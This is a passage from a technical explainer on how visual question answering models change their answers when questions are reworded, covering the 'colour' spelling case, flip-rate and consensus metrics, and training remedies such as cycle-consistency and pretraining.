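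An unfamiliar word also affects how the model processes the words after it, because every later step builds on the model's running summary of the question. Zhu and colleagues divide the image into a 14 × 14 grid, and at each word the model uses the image and the summary so far to assign different weights to the 196 cells. After an unfamiliar second word, it may give too much weight to the wrong part of the photograph by the time it reaches "tray". The weights were often misplaced to begin with. When the answer was an object in the picture, the most heavily weighted point fell inside that object only 24% of the time; such objects filled 12% of the image on average.

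A question that starts with "Which" still contains the informative word, such as "color" in "Which color is the jet?", so a person could answer it even if the first word were illegible. But every training question began with one of six words, so the model had no practice answering questions without them.

### Why the wrong answer was still a colour

When the model's answer about the tray changed from pink to green, it was still a colour. The four options explain this more simply than the idea that the model understood "colour" to be asking about colours. Workers wrote the three wrong answers after seeing the question and the right answer, but not the image. Zhu and colleagues told them to make the answers plausible and different in meaning, and someone who sees "What color is the tray?" and "Pink" will write three other colours. The model then had to choose a colour whether or not it understood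 the question.

The multiple-choice options also make some failures harder to detect. Zhu and colleagues tested a simpler version of their model with the question blanked out, and it still answered 42.2% of "what" questions correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing and 48.9% when it had both the question and the image. A correct answer to "What colour is the tray?" is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle the British spelling.

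A model can do so well without the question partly because the wrong answers, as *Being Negative but Constructively* (2017) points out, may have nothing to do with the image, which lets the model rule them out by a shortcut. The paper proposes automatic procedures for writing better wrong answers. Kafle and Kanan describe a system that rivalled ordinary baselines on Visual7W even when it used neither the question nor the image. It had learned from the offered answers alone which ones tended to be right.

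An open-ended test would better show whether the model had identified the topic of a question. If it answered "plastic" or "on the table" to "What colour is the tray?", it would have missed the topic. An answer of "green" would mean it had identified the topic, perhaps because few other words fit between "What" and "is the tray".

### Could something else explain the changed answers?

The model gives each option a score, the logarithm of its probability given the image I and the question q. The lead of the best answer a₁ over the runner-up a₂ is

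m = log p(a₁ | I, q) − log p(a₂ | I, q)

Rewording a question shifts the scores of the possible answers, and the model's answer changes if the shift exceeds the top answer's lead. This can happen because the shift is large or because the lead was tiny. According to the missing-word explanation, the shifts are large. The main rival explanation is that many correct answers had such small leads that almost any edit would have changed them, in which case the spelling of "colour" has no special importance.

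The rules on contractions give this rival explanation some support. "What's" is normal in both American and British English, so regional bias cannot explain the failures on it. Those failures were about as common as the ones on "Which" and "colour". Ordinary synonyms could also cause failures, as when "Where are the males?" replaced "Where are the men?"

But contractions may be a vocabulary problem. If the software splits "What's" into "What" and "'s", the model gets its usual opening word. If it deletes the apostrophe, the model gets "whats", which may be as unfamiliar as "colour". Ribeiro and colleagues do not discuss how the software handles apostrophes.

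In 42% of the comparisons in which workers and the search program both tried to reword a question, neither found an acceptable rewording that changed the answer. So some answers were fairly robust to rewording, but this does not show how robust the answers to the "color" questions were.

In the retraining experiment, adding reworded questions to the training data removed about nine tenths of the errors. Supplying the missing wordings is therefore enough to fix most of the problem, as one would expect if their absence had caused it. But retraining should also work on precarious answers. Once a model has learned to treat "colour" and "color" alike, switching between them hardly changes the scores, so even a tiny lead is enough to keep the answer the same. Ribeiro and colleagues also report one figure for all four rules together, so their result does not show how much of the improvement came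 from "colour".

A better way to separate the explanations is to compare "colour" with other edits to the same questions:

| Question | Are the words familiar? | Is the sentence form familiar? |
|---|---|---|
| "What colour is the tray?" | Probably not | Yes |
| "What blick is the tray?" | No | Yes |
| "The tray is what color?" | Yes | No |
| "What color is this tray?" | Yes | Yes |

"Blick" is a made-up word, but a person could still answer the question with four colours to choose from. If unseen words cause the failures, "colour" and "blick" should change about the same number of answers, and "this tray" far fewer. If the program replaces both words with an "unknown" symbol, the first two questions should always get identical answers, because the model receives identical input. If any small change in wording can easily alter the answers, "this tray" should change nearly as many as "colour".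 If "The tray is what color?" changes many answers, that would show that an unusual sentence form can cause mistakes even when every word is familiar, which is relevant to "Which" and perhaps to contractions.

A researcher could test the role of the data directly by replacing "color" with "colour" in all the training questions that contain it and retraining the model. If the missing spelling was the cause, the new model should do well on questions with "colour" and poorly on those with "color". Retraining with "colour" in 1%, 5% and 20% of these questions would show how many examples the model needs, and so whether a small minority of workers using British spelling could have prevented the failure.

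### When the wording contains a clue

Collection can also make a model sensitive to wording without leaving any word out. People who write questions while looking at a picture tend to include words that narrow down the answer, and a model can come to depend on them. Kafle and Kanan tested this in 2016 on the winner of that year's VQA Challenge, a competition based on the 2015 VQA dataset. They selected photographs of seven common sports and asked which sport people were playing, in three wordings with 5,237 questions each:

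| Wording | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| "What are they doing?" | 33.6% |
| "What are they playing?" | 78% |
| "What sport are they playing?" | 86.4% |

Kafle and Kanan conclude that VQA systems depend too much on language clues that annotators often include. Missing vocabulary is an unlikely explanation, because "doing", unlike "colour", is a common word that must have appeared many times in the training data. Poor image recognition is not the main problem either. The gap between the first and last wordings is about 2,765 questions, so for at least that many photographs the model must have named the sport when the question mentioned sport but not when it asked what the people were doing.

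The three wordings are not equally specific. "Standing", "running" or "waiting for the ball" may be a good answer to "What are they doing?" but not to "What sport are they playing?" Some of the model's "errors" on the first wording may therefore have been correct descriptions of the picture. Even "playing baseball" could have been marked wrong, since Kafle and Kanan do not explain whether they accepted it in place of "baseball". In an example they show from another model, the answer to "What are they doing?" has this form.

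The 8.4-point difference between "playing" and "what sport" is harder to dismiss. Both questions ask for something that people play, and most photographs of a match allow only one sensible answer. The questions are still not strict rewordings of each other, because "What are they playing?" also allows answers such as "a game". The much larger gap between "doing" and "playing" probably includes both real failures and fair answers to a vaguer question, but we can't tell from the accuracies alone how much of the gap each explains.

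Kafle and Kanan give a cleaner example, though it involves only one photograph. One model answered "yes" to "Is the weather rainy in the picture?" and "no" to "Is it rainy in the picture?", which mean the same thing. To study language bias, they also asked the challenge winner "Are there any people in the photo?", "Is there a person in the picture?" and "Is there a person in the photo?", with 38,514 questions in each wording. The right answer to all three is the same for any photograph, so the results could have shown how often the model's answer changed with the wording. But Kafle and Kanan report only the combined accuracy, 47%, which is slightly worse than guessing.

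## How is a changed answer counted, and what does the percentage mean?

The 2.2% figure for color → colour is a share of all the questions that the Visual7W model first answered correctly, but the rule can affect only those that contain "color". If 10% of the correctly answered questions contained "color", the model would have gotten 22% of that group wrong after the spelling change.

The true share seems to be close to that. Jabri, Joulin and van der Maaten (2016), in *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines*, report about 5,000 questions about colours among the 42,031 test questions in Visual7W's telling task, or 12%. If the validation questions are similar, the sum goes like this:

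- The model answered 55.6% of 28,020 validation questions correctly, or about 15,580.
- The "colour" rule turned 2.2% of these, about 340, into wrong answers.
- About 12% of the right answers, or 1,850, were to questions about colours.
- The loss among those is 340 out of 1,850, or roughly 18%.

The same 340 answers are also 1.2% of all validation questions.

The 18% figure is calculated as if the model was as accurate on colours as on everything else, but it may have been less accurate. Jabri and colleagues' best model scored 67.1% overall but only about 57% on colours and shapes. With a similar gap, the tray model would have started with fewer right answers about colours, and the rate would be about 23%. Some questions about colours may also not contain the word "color". A reasonable estimate of the rate is a fifth.

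So the model did not fail on every question with the British spelling, a possibility Nie had raised. But keeping a right answer is a weak test when there are only four options. A simpler Visual7W model did nearly as well on "what" questions with the question blanked out as with it shown, so a model could get almost no information from "What colour is the tray?" and still keep most of its right answers.

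Another figure from the same experiments has an unclear denominator. The flip rates of the four rules add up to 11.5%, yet Ribeiro and colleagues report an error of 12.6% on the rule-altered questions before retraining. If both were shares of all right answers, with one rule applied per question, the error could not exceed 11.5%. Perhaps the 12.6% leaves out questions that no rule changes, or perhaps the team applied several rules to one question, for example by changing "What color is the tray?" to "Which colour is the tray?"

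### Several flip rates from one set of answers

Suppose that a model answers five questions about colours, each in four wordings. The answers here are invented.

| Object (right answer) | "What color is the …?" (original) | "What colour is the …?" | "Which color is the …?" | "What's the color of the …?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hat (pink) | pink | green | green | pink |
| Sofa (gray) | gray | gray | gray | gray |
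| Wall (white) | white | white | white | white |
| Bus (red) | blue | red | blue | blue |
| Cup (white) | black | black | black | brown |

Let N be the number of questions, f(q) the answer to an original question q, and f(q′) the answer to a rewording q′. C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and # means "the number of". Four common measures then give four different results:

| Measure | Formula | Result |
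|---|---|---|
| Right-to-wrong flips among right answers, "colour" only | #{q: C(q) = 1 and C(q′) = 0} / #{q: C(q) = 1} | 1/3 = 33% |
| Flips in either direction, "colour" only | #{q: f(q′) ≠ f(q)} / N | 2/5 = 40% |
| Questions flipped by at least one rewording | #{q: f(q′) ≠ f(q) for some q′} / N | 3/5 = 60% |
| Share of all rewordings that flip | #{q′: f(q′) ≠ f(q)} / #{q′} | 4/15 = 27% |

Ribeiro and colleagues use the right-to-wrong measure. The bus does not count under that measure because the model's original answer was wrong. The cup counts only under the last two measures, and would not count at all in a study that compares only whether the answers are correct, rather than the answers themselves.

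It is easy to mix these up, even within one paper. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, a benchmark of questions about chest X-rays, define a flip rate as the share of questions with at least one changed answer, but their main table of results gives the share of rewordings. One model has a rate of 6.7% there and 18.2% in a later table on images from the same hospital. (The later table covers only questions about whether a finding is present, so the denominator may not explain the whole gap.)

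All four measures also depend on which wording counts as the original. If the person who wrote the bus question had used "colour", the original answer would be "red", and all three rewordings would flip the answer instead of just one. A symmetric alternative is the share of all pairs of wordings that get different answers. For the bus this is three pairs out of six, whichever wording is the original. On 500 questions, Sadanandan and Behzadan found that the symmetric rate ranked models in the same order as their usual rate. They prefer to measure against an original because a hospital's protocol may well contain a standard question.

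### The consensus score and answer entropy

Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*, proposed a stricter measure for questions that people had reworded three times, giving four wordings each. The consensus score CS(k) is the share of groups of k wordings in which the model answers every one correctly. If the model gets c of n wordings right, then

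CS(k) = (number of ways to choose k from c) / (number of ways to choose k from n)

and the score for a dataset is the average over its questions. Take four wordings, A to D, with only D answered wrongly:

- CS(1) = 3/4, since three of the four wordings are right.
- CS(2) = 3/6 = 1/2. The six pairs are AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD, and three of them leave out D.
- CS(3) = 1/4, because ABC is the only group of three without D.
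- CS(4) = 0, because the only group of four includes D.

The consensus score depends on both accuracy and consistency. A model that answers "black" to every wording of a question about a white cup is consistent but scores zero on every measure from CS(1) to CS(4). The drop from CS(1) to CS(4) is a better indicator of consistency than either score alone. If a model has 60% accuracy on each of four wordings, CS(4) is 60% when it gets the same questions right every time, but 13% (0.6⁴) when its mistakes are independent across wordings.

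The score can also stay the same when the answer changes. Shah and colleagues count an answer as correct if its VQA accuracy is above zero, meaning at least one of the ten people gave it. A model could switch from "gray" to "silver" and keep a perfect score if at least one person gave each answer.

Answer entropy does not involve right answers at all. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, collect a model's answers to all versions of a question and calculate

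H = −Σ pₐ log pₐ

where pₐ is the share of versions that got answer a. With logarithms to base 2, the hat in the example (two "pink", two "green") has an entropy of 1 bit. The bus (three "blue", one "red") has 0.81, and the sofa has 0. Rosenfeld and colleagues call a question stable if its entropy is zero, which means that no version changed the answer. Above zero, entropy separates an even split from a single odd answer, while the "at least one" measure treats them alike.

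Entropy works only if answers with the same meaning are worded the same. Otherwise, "Pink" and "It's pink" would count as two answers, so Rosenfeld and colleagues use questions with a few fixed answers or ask for a single word or phrase.

### Why more rewordings give a higher rate

The share of questions flipped by at least one rewording can only rise as researchers try more rewordings. If each has a probability p of changing the answer, independently of the others, then k of them change it at least once with probability

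1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each rewording independently has a 4% chance of changing a model's answer, one rewording per question changes the answer to about 4% of questions. With ten rewordings per question, about 34% of questions have at least one changed answer, even though the model is no more fragile.

Independence is a poor assumption, though, because some answers are much easier to change than others. Suppose a tenth of the questions flip 40% of the time and the rest never do. The average is still 4% per rewording, but ten rewordings flip only 10% of questions, because the same questions flip repeatedly.

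Real results fall between these cases. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, reworded problems for text-only language models and then checked how many flips they would have found with fewer rewordings:

| Rewordings per problem | Problems with at least one flip | Expected if flips were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 50% | 68% |
| 10 | 62% | 89% |

Changes to images show the same pattern. When Rosenfeld and colleagues altered each image in 27 small ways, such as shifting it by a few pixels, one model changed its answer on 7% of the altered versions, and 36% of the images had at least one changed answer. If each altered version had an independent 7% chance of changing the answer, 86% of the images would have had at least one.

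Much of this comes from answers with only a tiny lead over the runner-up, because many rewordings can overturn them. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, tested this on yes/no questions about chest X-rays. They measured the model's uncertainty from its probabilities for "yes" and "no" on a single wording. This measure is also called entropy, but it is not the answer entropy above. In about 82% of pairs made up of one question whose answer flipped and one whose answer did not, the model was less certain about the one that flipped.

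Even when a model is confident in a right answer, rewording the question can make it answer wrongly. Thakur and colleagues found that rewording made models get 38.1% of their low-confidence right answers wrong, and 18.5% of their high-confidence ones. A model can also fail on several rewordings because they share a feature. "What colour is the tray?" and "Which colour is the tray?" contain the same unfamiliar spelling, so if a model fails on the first, testing it on the second adds little new information.

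An "at least one" rate means little without the number of rewordings. In *PSF-Med*, questions have 2.7 rewordings on average for the American images and 4.0 for the Spanish ones. A model equally sensitive to rewording on both sets would still appear less consistent on the Spanish images, because its answers would have more chances to change. Researchers can correct for this by drawing the same number of rewordings at random for every question.

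### Why accuracy can hold while answers change

Right-to-wrong flips are a natural thing to count when debugging, but a rewording can also turn wrong answers into right ones. For any single rewording,

new accuracy = old accuracy − losses + gains

with all four as shares of the same N questions. In the invented example, "colour" loses the hat and gains the bus. Accuracy is 60% with either spelling, although two of the five answers changed. Someone who looked only at accuracy would see no effect, while someone who started only from right answers would conclude that British spelling makes the model worse.

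The 2.2% therefore does not measure how far the Visual7W model's accuracy fell, which was at most 1.2 percentage points. Ribeiro and colleagues do not report how many wrong answers became right. If wrong answers about colours changed as often as right ones, and a third of the changed wrong answers became right by luck, about 90 answers would have become right and accuracy would have fallen by 0.9 points.

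Thakur and colleagues count both directions. They tested eight models on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-Hard (harder mathematics) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects). One language model reworded the problems, a second discarded rewordings that changed the right answer, and a third marked the results. Their two rates share a denominator:

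losses = #{q: C(q) = 1 and C(q′) = 0 for some q′} / N

gains = #{q: C(q) = 0 and C(q′) = 1 for some q′} / N

Mistral-7B, for example, answered 54.8% of the original MMLU questions correctly. Under at least one rewording, its answer changed from right to wrong on 40.6% of the questions and from wrong to right on 37.6%, so the losses and gains nearly cancel.

These are "at least one" counts, so they do not mean that any particular rewording would leave accuracy almost unchanged. Making more attempts also inflates them. Thakur and colleagues report an average of 20.2 rewordings per problem in one place and roughly 13 in another. A model guessing at random among four options would be right at least once in 20 attempts 99.7% of the time, so some of the gains on MMLU may be luck rather than capabilities that the original wording had concealed, as Thakur and colleagues interpret them.

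They also conclude that the best models' scores depend most on wording. This conclusion rests on the choice of denominator, as their results on GSM8K show:

| Model | Accuracy on original wording | Losses as a share of all problems | Losses as a share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.8% | 56.8% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.4% | 45.6% | 94% |

GPT-OSS-20B lost more correct answers than Mistral-7B because it started with almost twice as many. By the measure Ribeiro and colleagues use, Mistral-7B is much more fragile.

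Thakur and colleagues point to a correlation of 0.98 between a model's accuracy and its losses minus its gains. But suppose that every model lost the same share a of its right answers and gained the same share b of its wrong ones. With accuracy A, losses minus gains would be

aA − b(1 − A) = (a + b)A − b

which rises in a straight line with A. The correlation would be perfect even though no model was more sensitive than another.

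### False flips

Some apparent flips have nothing to do with how the model handles wording, most obviously when a rewording changes the question's meaning. If a model answers "yes" to "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "no" to "Can a pneumothorax be ruled out?", it has been consistent. Sadanandan and Behzadan used a language model to check the rewordings in *PSF-Med*, and it rejected 93.3% of those that involved negation. Their study of uncertainty kept some such rewordings, but these accounted for only ten of the 114 questions that flipped. People make fewer errors of this kind. Shah and colleagues' reviewers rejected about 1% of human rewordings (1,320 of 121,512).

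Spelling variants should avoid this problem, but a carelessly written search-and-replace rule can reintroduce it. British English uses "metre" for the unit of length and "meter" for the device, so a rule that changes every "meter" to "metre" would misspell "parking meter".

Answer matching is a bigger risk for spelling tests. If a model answers "gray" to "What color is the jet?" and "grey" to "What colour is the jet?", a person would call the answers consistent, but a program that compares strings would record a flip. It would also mark "grey" wrong if the reference answer is "gray". Rosenfeld and colleagues' clean-up removes differences in case, trailing full stops and spaces, but would not merge the two spellings. Mismatched answer spellings cannot explain the 2018 result, because the Visual7W model chose among four fixed options.

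Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, show that the marking method can greatly affect how much a model's accuracy varies between prompts. They gave text-only models the same questions in 12 prompt templates, which differed in their instructions and answer format. On a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points, when the team took the option with the highest calculated probability as its answer. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points when another language model judged Gemma-2's written answers instead.

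The human check by Hua and colleagues supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that sensitivity to prompts is largely an artefact of evaluation. People marked answers to 300 questions, each asked with 12 templates. For 73% of the questions the answers were all right or all wrong, and for the other 27% they switched between right and wrong at least once. For Gemma-2 on the science questions, 14% switched even though its accuracy hardly changed, presumably because gains and losses cancelled out.

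Answers that cannot be classified can bias the count in either direction. Sadanandan and Behzadan used keywords to sort free-text answers into "yes" and "no", and excluded the 3.2% to 8.7% of responses they could not classify. These included refusals, hedges such as "possibly", and answers like "Yes, there is no pneumothorax". Counting every unclear response as a flip would exaggerate inconsistency, but excluding them all can understate it, since a model that goes from "yes" to "possibly" has changed its answer in a way that matters to a doctor.

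Random sampling is the last common cause. Many vision-language models choose each token partly by chance, so the same question can get two different answers. The probability that two independent runs disagree is

1 − Σ pₐ²

where pₐ is now the probability of answer a in a single run. If a model says "pink" 90% of the time and "red" 10%, two runs of the identical question disagree 18% of the time. Researchers often turn sampling off so that the model always takes the most probable token. This removes most of the noise but makes small shifts look large: when the probability of "pink" slips from 51% to 49%, the answer changes completely.

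### What a fair test of "colour" needs

A test of spelling variants should use matched pairs with the same image, question and answer options, so that only the spelling differs. It should include only questions that contain the respelled word, or report those questions separately, because the others dilute the result, as they do in the 2.2% figure. Marking should accept both spellings in answers.

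Spelling changes also need their own percentage instead of being averaged with other rewordings. *Say It Another Way* (2025), which compares types of paraphrase for text-only models, found that different types can have opposite effects and that averaging often hides them.

If the model samples its answers, researchers should ask each version of the question several times. They can then compare how often the answers to the "color" and "colour" versions differ with how often the answers from two runs of the "color" version differ, and attribute only the excess to the wording.

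Even without sampling, a test needs a neutral edit as a control, such as "What color is this tray?" for "What color is the tray?" In Thakur and colleagues' tests, even the mildest of 32 kinds of change, adding whitespace, made 11.7% of right answers wrong. A 12% flip rate for "colour" in those models would therefore not be evidence of a problem with British spelling. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), which studies differences between languages, includes a comparable control. It compares original English with English machine-translated into another language and back.

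Suppose a test has 500 questions containing "color". Changing it to "colour" flips the answers to 40 questions, and the neutral edit flips 30, including 15 that the spelling change also flips. So 25 flip only with "colour" and 15 only with the neutral edit. The difference is 10 questions, with a standard error of about √(25 + 15), or 6.3, so chance could easily produce it. With 5,000 questions and the same proportions, the difference would be 100 and the standard error 20, which would be strong evidence that the spelling itself matters.

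## Did later tests and training methods make answers consistent?

Between 2019 and 2023, researchers tested task-specific and early pretrained VQA models on many more kinds of rewording, and most teams proposed a remedy too. Answers became more consistent, mainly through pretraining, but even the best models still got many questions right in one wording and wrong in another. Remedies built for particular kinds of rewording worked much better on those kinds than on others, though only one team measured both.

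### Rewordings written by people

Shah and colleagues built the first large test, VQA-Rephrasings, in 2019. They took one question for each of 40,504 photographs in the validation set of VQA v2, the more balanced successor to the 2015 VQA dataset, and had people write three rewordings of each question. These workers saw the original question and its correct answer, and their rewordings had to have the same answer.

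Most of the published examples are good rewordings, such as "What is the quantity of parking meters present?" for "How many parking meters do you see?" But another rewording of the same question was "Do you know how many parking meters are there?", which a model could answer literally with "yes". The rewordings did not have to mean exactly the same thing as the originals, so a few of the errors below may be reasonable answers to a slightly different question.

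The team tested four models. BUTD won the VQA Challenge in 2017, and Pythia won it in 2018. BAN was the most accurate single model at the time, and MUTAN was older and weaker. The table also includes versions retrained with the team's remedy, cycle-consistent training. CS(1) and CS(4) are consensus scores. CS(4) is the share of questions a model answered correctly in all four wordings.

| Model | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on rewordings | CS(1) | CS(4) |
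|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAN | 59.1% | 46.9% | 56.7% | 32.8% |
| BUTD | 61.5% | 51.2% | 60.6% | 34.5% |
| BUTD, retrained | 62.4% | 52.6% | 61.7% | 42.6% |
| Pythia | 64.1% | 54.2% | 63.4% | 39.5% |
| Pythia, retrained | 64.5% | 55.7% | 64.4% | 44.3% |
| BAN | 65.0% | 55.9% | 64.9% | 39.9% |
| BAN, retrained | 65.9% | 56.6% | 65.8% | 48.2% |

Before retraining, every model lost 9 to 12 percentage points of accuracy on the reworded questions. This is a net loss, so at least that share of answers must have changed.

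The published consensus scores cannot all follow the published formula. With four wordings per question, CS(2) − 2·CS(3) + CS(4) equals one sixth of the share of questions on which the model gets exactly two wordings right, so it cannot be negative. But for BAN before retraining, the published scores give 53.08 − 94.90 + 39.87 = −1.95, and the result is also negative for MUTAN and for both versions of Pythia. Rounding is far too small to explain these negative values. The accuracies are therefore safer evidence than the consensus scores.

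### Making a model answer its own rewordings

Cycle-consistent training adds a second network, which writes questions. Take a photograph of a pink tray and the training question "What color is the tray?" The training works like this:

1. The VQA model answers the question, ideally with "pink".
2. The question generator receives this answer and the image, and writes a new question, such as "What is the color of the tray?"
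3. The VQA model answers the new question too, and training penalises it if the answer is not "pink".

In symbols, training tries to minimise

L = L_F(A, A′) + λ_G · L_G(Q, Q′) + λ_C · L_cycle(A, A″)

where A is the right answer, A′ the model's answer to the original question Q, Q′ the generated question, and A″ the answer to Q′. The first term penalises wrong answers, the second penalises generated questions that stray from the original, and the third penalises wrong answers to the generated questions. Shah and colleagues set λ_G to 1 and λ_C to 0.5.

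An answer like "yes" fits countless questions about a photograph, so the generator receives the model's probabilities for all possible answers, along with image features weighted towards the regions that the model used for its first answer. Many of the generated questions are still bad, so the team discards a question unless the VQA model answers it correctly or its representation is very similar to the original's (a cosine similarity above 0.9). Without this filter, BUTD's accuracy on ordinary validation questions fell from 65.4% to 60.8%, and with it the accuracy was 65.5%. The team also waits for 5,500 training steps before switching on the third term, because two untrained networks could otherwise settle on useless outputs that happen to agree.

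The retrained models look much more consistent by CS(4), which rose by 5 to 8 points. But accuracy on the rewordings rose by only 0.7 to 1.5 points, and accuracy on the originals rose too. For BAN, the gap between the two grew slightly, from 9.1 points to 9.3. Both results could be true if the retrained models' mistakes fell on fewer questions, with more wordings of each question answered wrongly. However, the size of the CS(4) improvement is doubtful because of the impossible scores.

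The method does little to encourage unusual rewordings, because the generator learns to reproduce the original questions. Kant, Moudgil and colleagues (2020), in *Contrast and Classify*, noticed this lack of variety and used machine translation instead. They translated each training question into another language and back with 88 pairs of translation models, which gave 27 different rewordings on average. They kept only those that a sentence encoder scored at least 0.95 for similarity to the original, then picked three at random. The average similarity before filtering was 0.88, so the filter removed many of the more unusual rewordings along with the bad ones.

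Kant and colleagues also changed how the model learns from these rewordings. Ordinary training treats every question as a separate example and makes no use of the fact that two of them mean the same thing. Their method alternates it with *contrastive* training, which compares the model's internal representations of different examples. For an example i and its rewording p, the penalty is

−log [ exp(s(i, p)/T) / Σ exp(s(i, k)/T) ]

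where s is the cosine similarity of two representations, the sum covers every other example k in the batch, and T is a constant. The penalty is small when the rewording is much closer to the original than the other examples are. The batches include similar questions with different answers, and other questions about the same photograph. These stop the model from achieving consistency by ignoring the question or the image.

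On VQA-Rephrasings, the method improved the consensus score by 1.63% over a baseline the team had already strengthened. Accuracy on VQA v2 rose by 0.78%. These gains are modest, but they show some transfer between sources of rewordings, because the training used machine translations and the test used human rewordings.

### Changing one word or phrase at a time

A person who rewords a question often changes several things at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused a model's mistake. Whitehead, Wu and colleagues (2020) object to human paraphrases for this reason in *Learning from Lexical Perturbations for Consistent Visual Question Answering*, and also consider them expensive, too long and full of filler phrases. They rejected machine translation for their test because it often alters the meaning.

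They instead took substitution rules from two existing language resources: the Paraphrase Database, which holds over 100 million paraphrases mined from text, and WordNet, a database of relations between words. Applied to VQA v2 validation questions, the rules produced 36,175 altered questions of three types:

| Type of change | Example rules | Change in accuracy, four models |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | car → automobile; refrigerator → fridge | −1.8 to −3.2 points |
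| Phrase | be considered → be viewed as | −0.4 to −1.7 points |
| Antonym | open → closed; wet → dry | −10.1 to −12.1 points |

Unlike a rewording, swapping a word for its antonym reverses the right answer, as when "Is the window open?" becomes "Is the window closed?" Antonyms therefore serve as a control, testing whether a model's answer changes when a single word changes the question's meaning.

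True rewordings hurt performance much less here than in VQA-Rephrasings. BAN lost 1.8 points on synonyms and 0.4 on phrases, compared with 9.1 on the human rewordings. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but small substitutions evidently account for little of the loss on human rewordings. The rest may come from unusual sentence structure, the combined effect of several changes, or slight shifts in meaning.

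Whitehead and colleagues suggest that phrase changes are fairly harmless because they mostly affect linking words that a model can ignore, while a word like "car" names what the question is about.

Their remedy is for *module networks*, which answer a question by combining small components with specific jobs. To answer "Which country's flag is displayed behind the TV?", such a network might find the TV, shift its attention to what is behind it, and then describe the flag. It should follow the same steps if "is displayed" becomes "appears". At each step t, the network gives each component a weight, so the team added a penalty for any difference between the weights for the original question, w, and those for the altered one, w̃:

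L_m = λ Σₜ d(wₜ, w̃ₜ)

where d measures the distance between two sets of weights. This requires consistency in how the model reaches an answer as well as in the answer itself. The most accurate of their three module networks, XNM, originally answered both questions of a pair correctly 68.8% of the time, and the new training raised this to 74.4%. The antonym pairs improved most (76.0% to 84.7%), followed by synonyms (67.6% to 72.9%). Phrase changes barely improved (60.7% to 61.8%).

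### Training on machine paraphrases and altered images

In *Semantic Equivalent Adversarial Data Augmentation for Visual Question Answering*, Tang, Ma and colleagues (2020) returned to the approach of Ribeiro and colleagues. They made paraphrases by translating questions into French and Portuguese and back, and ranked them with the same equivalence score. They call the paraphrases adversarial, but they chose the highest-scoring one for each question without checking whether it changed the model's answer.

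BUTD changed its answer on 36.7% of these paraphrases, counting changes in any direction. Its accuracy fell from 63.3% on the original questions to 54.0% on the paraphrases.

The team then retrained BUTD on a mixture of original and altered examples. The altered images were adversarial, meaning that at each training step the program shifted the image features slightly in the direction that most increased the model's error. For each original example, the team made two altered images, one to fool the model on each version of the question, and paired both images with both versions to get four new examples. Using these throughout training worsened results on ordinary questions, so the team added them only from the 10th to the 15th of 25 passes through the data.

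| | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on paraphrases | Flip rate on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 63.3% | 54.0% | 36.7% |
| BUTD, retrained | 65.2% | 63.2% | 18.8% |

The gap in accuracy nearly disappeared, but almost a fifth of the answers still changed. Some of these changes may be correct, because some paraphrases may have altered the meaning of the question. Four people judged a sample of 100 paraphrases and rated an average of 84% as similar in meaning to the original.

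It's also unclear how much the paraphrases contributed to the halved flip rate. Tang and colleagues trained versions of the model with only altered questions or only altered images, but they don't report how often each version changed its answer. They give only accuracy on ordinary questions, where the altered images helped slightly more. Since they trained and tested on the same kind of paraphrase, the lower flip rate may not extend to wordings that a translation system would not produce.

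### Does pretraining close the gap?

Pretraining on large text collections can expose a model to more wordings than VQA questions contain. Jolly and Kapoor tested this approach on VQA-Rephrasings in *Can Pre-training help VQA with Lexical Variations?* They replaced BUTD's question encoder with SBERT, a version of the pretrained language model BERT that turns whole sentences into vectors. They also trained three versions of LXMERT, a model for text and images that is more complex than BUTD, varying only the amount of pretraining.

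| Model | Originals | Rewordings | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD with its usual encoder | 63.13% | 54.27% | 8.86 |
| BUTD with SBERT | 62.50% | 57.21% | 5.29 |
| LXMERT, no pretraining | 63.86% | 54.79% | 9.07 |
| LXMERT, language part pretrained | 64.86% | 58.21% | 6.65 |
| LXMERT, fully pretrained on text and images | 73.61% | 66.27% | 7.34 |

The three LXMERT rows are the most useful because they share the same model design. Without pretraining, LXMERT was about as sensitive to rewording as the simpler BUTD. Starting from BERT's weights added 3.4 points on the reworded questions but only 1.0 on the originals. So the benefit came from the language the model had already learned, and a more complex design did little by itself.

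Jolly and Kapoor also compared the encoders directly. An original question and its rewordings had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with SBERT and 0.60 with BUTD's usual encoder. When they reduced each question to its keywords, the keywords and the full question had a similarity of 0.85 with SBERT and 0.64 with the usual encoder. They concluded that SBERT handles rewording by relying on the keywords, which rewordings tend to share.

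An encoder that relies on keywords may miss a small word that changes the question's meaning. It would also do less to keep answers consistent when the rewording replaces a keyword.

Every version still had a large gap in accuracy between original and reworded questions. The fully pretrained LXMERT did best overall, but its accuracy fell 7.34 points from 73.61 on the rewordings, a relative drop of about 10%. Li, Gan and Liu (2020), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Pre-trained Models*, point out that LXMERT's pretraining used VQA v2 validation questions, the source of the original questions in VQA-Rephrasings. Familiarity with those exact questions may have raised its score on the originals and widened the gap. The version with only BERT's weights does not have this problem, and its gap was nearly as large.

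Li and colleagues measured consensus scores for UNITER, another pretrained model. Without special training for consistency, the smaller version answered 56.3% of questions correctly in all four wordings, compared with 48.2% for BAN with cycle-consistent training. The larger version reached 60.9%.

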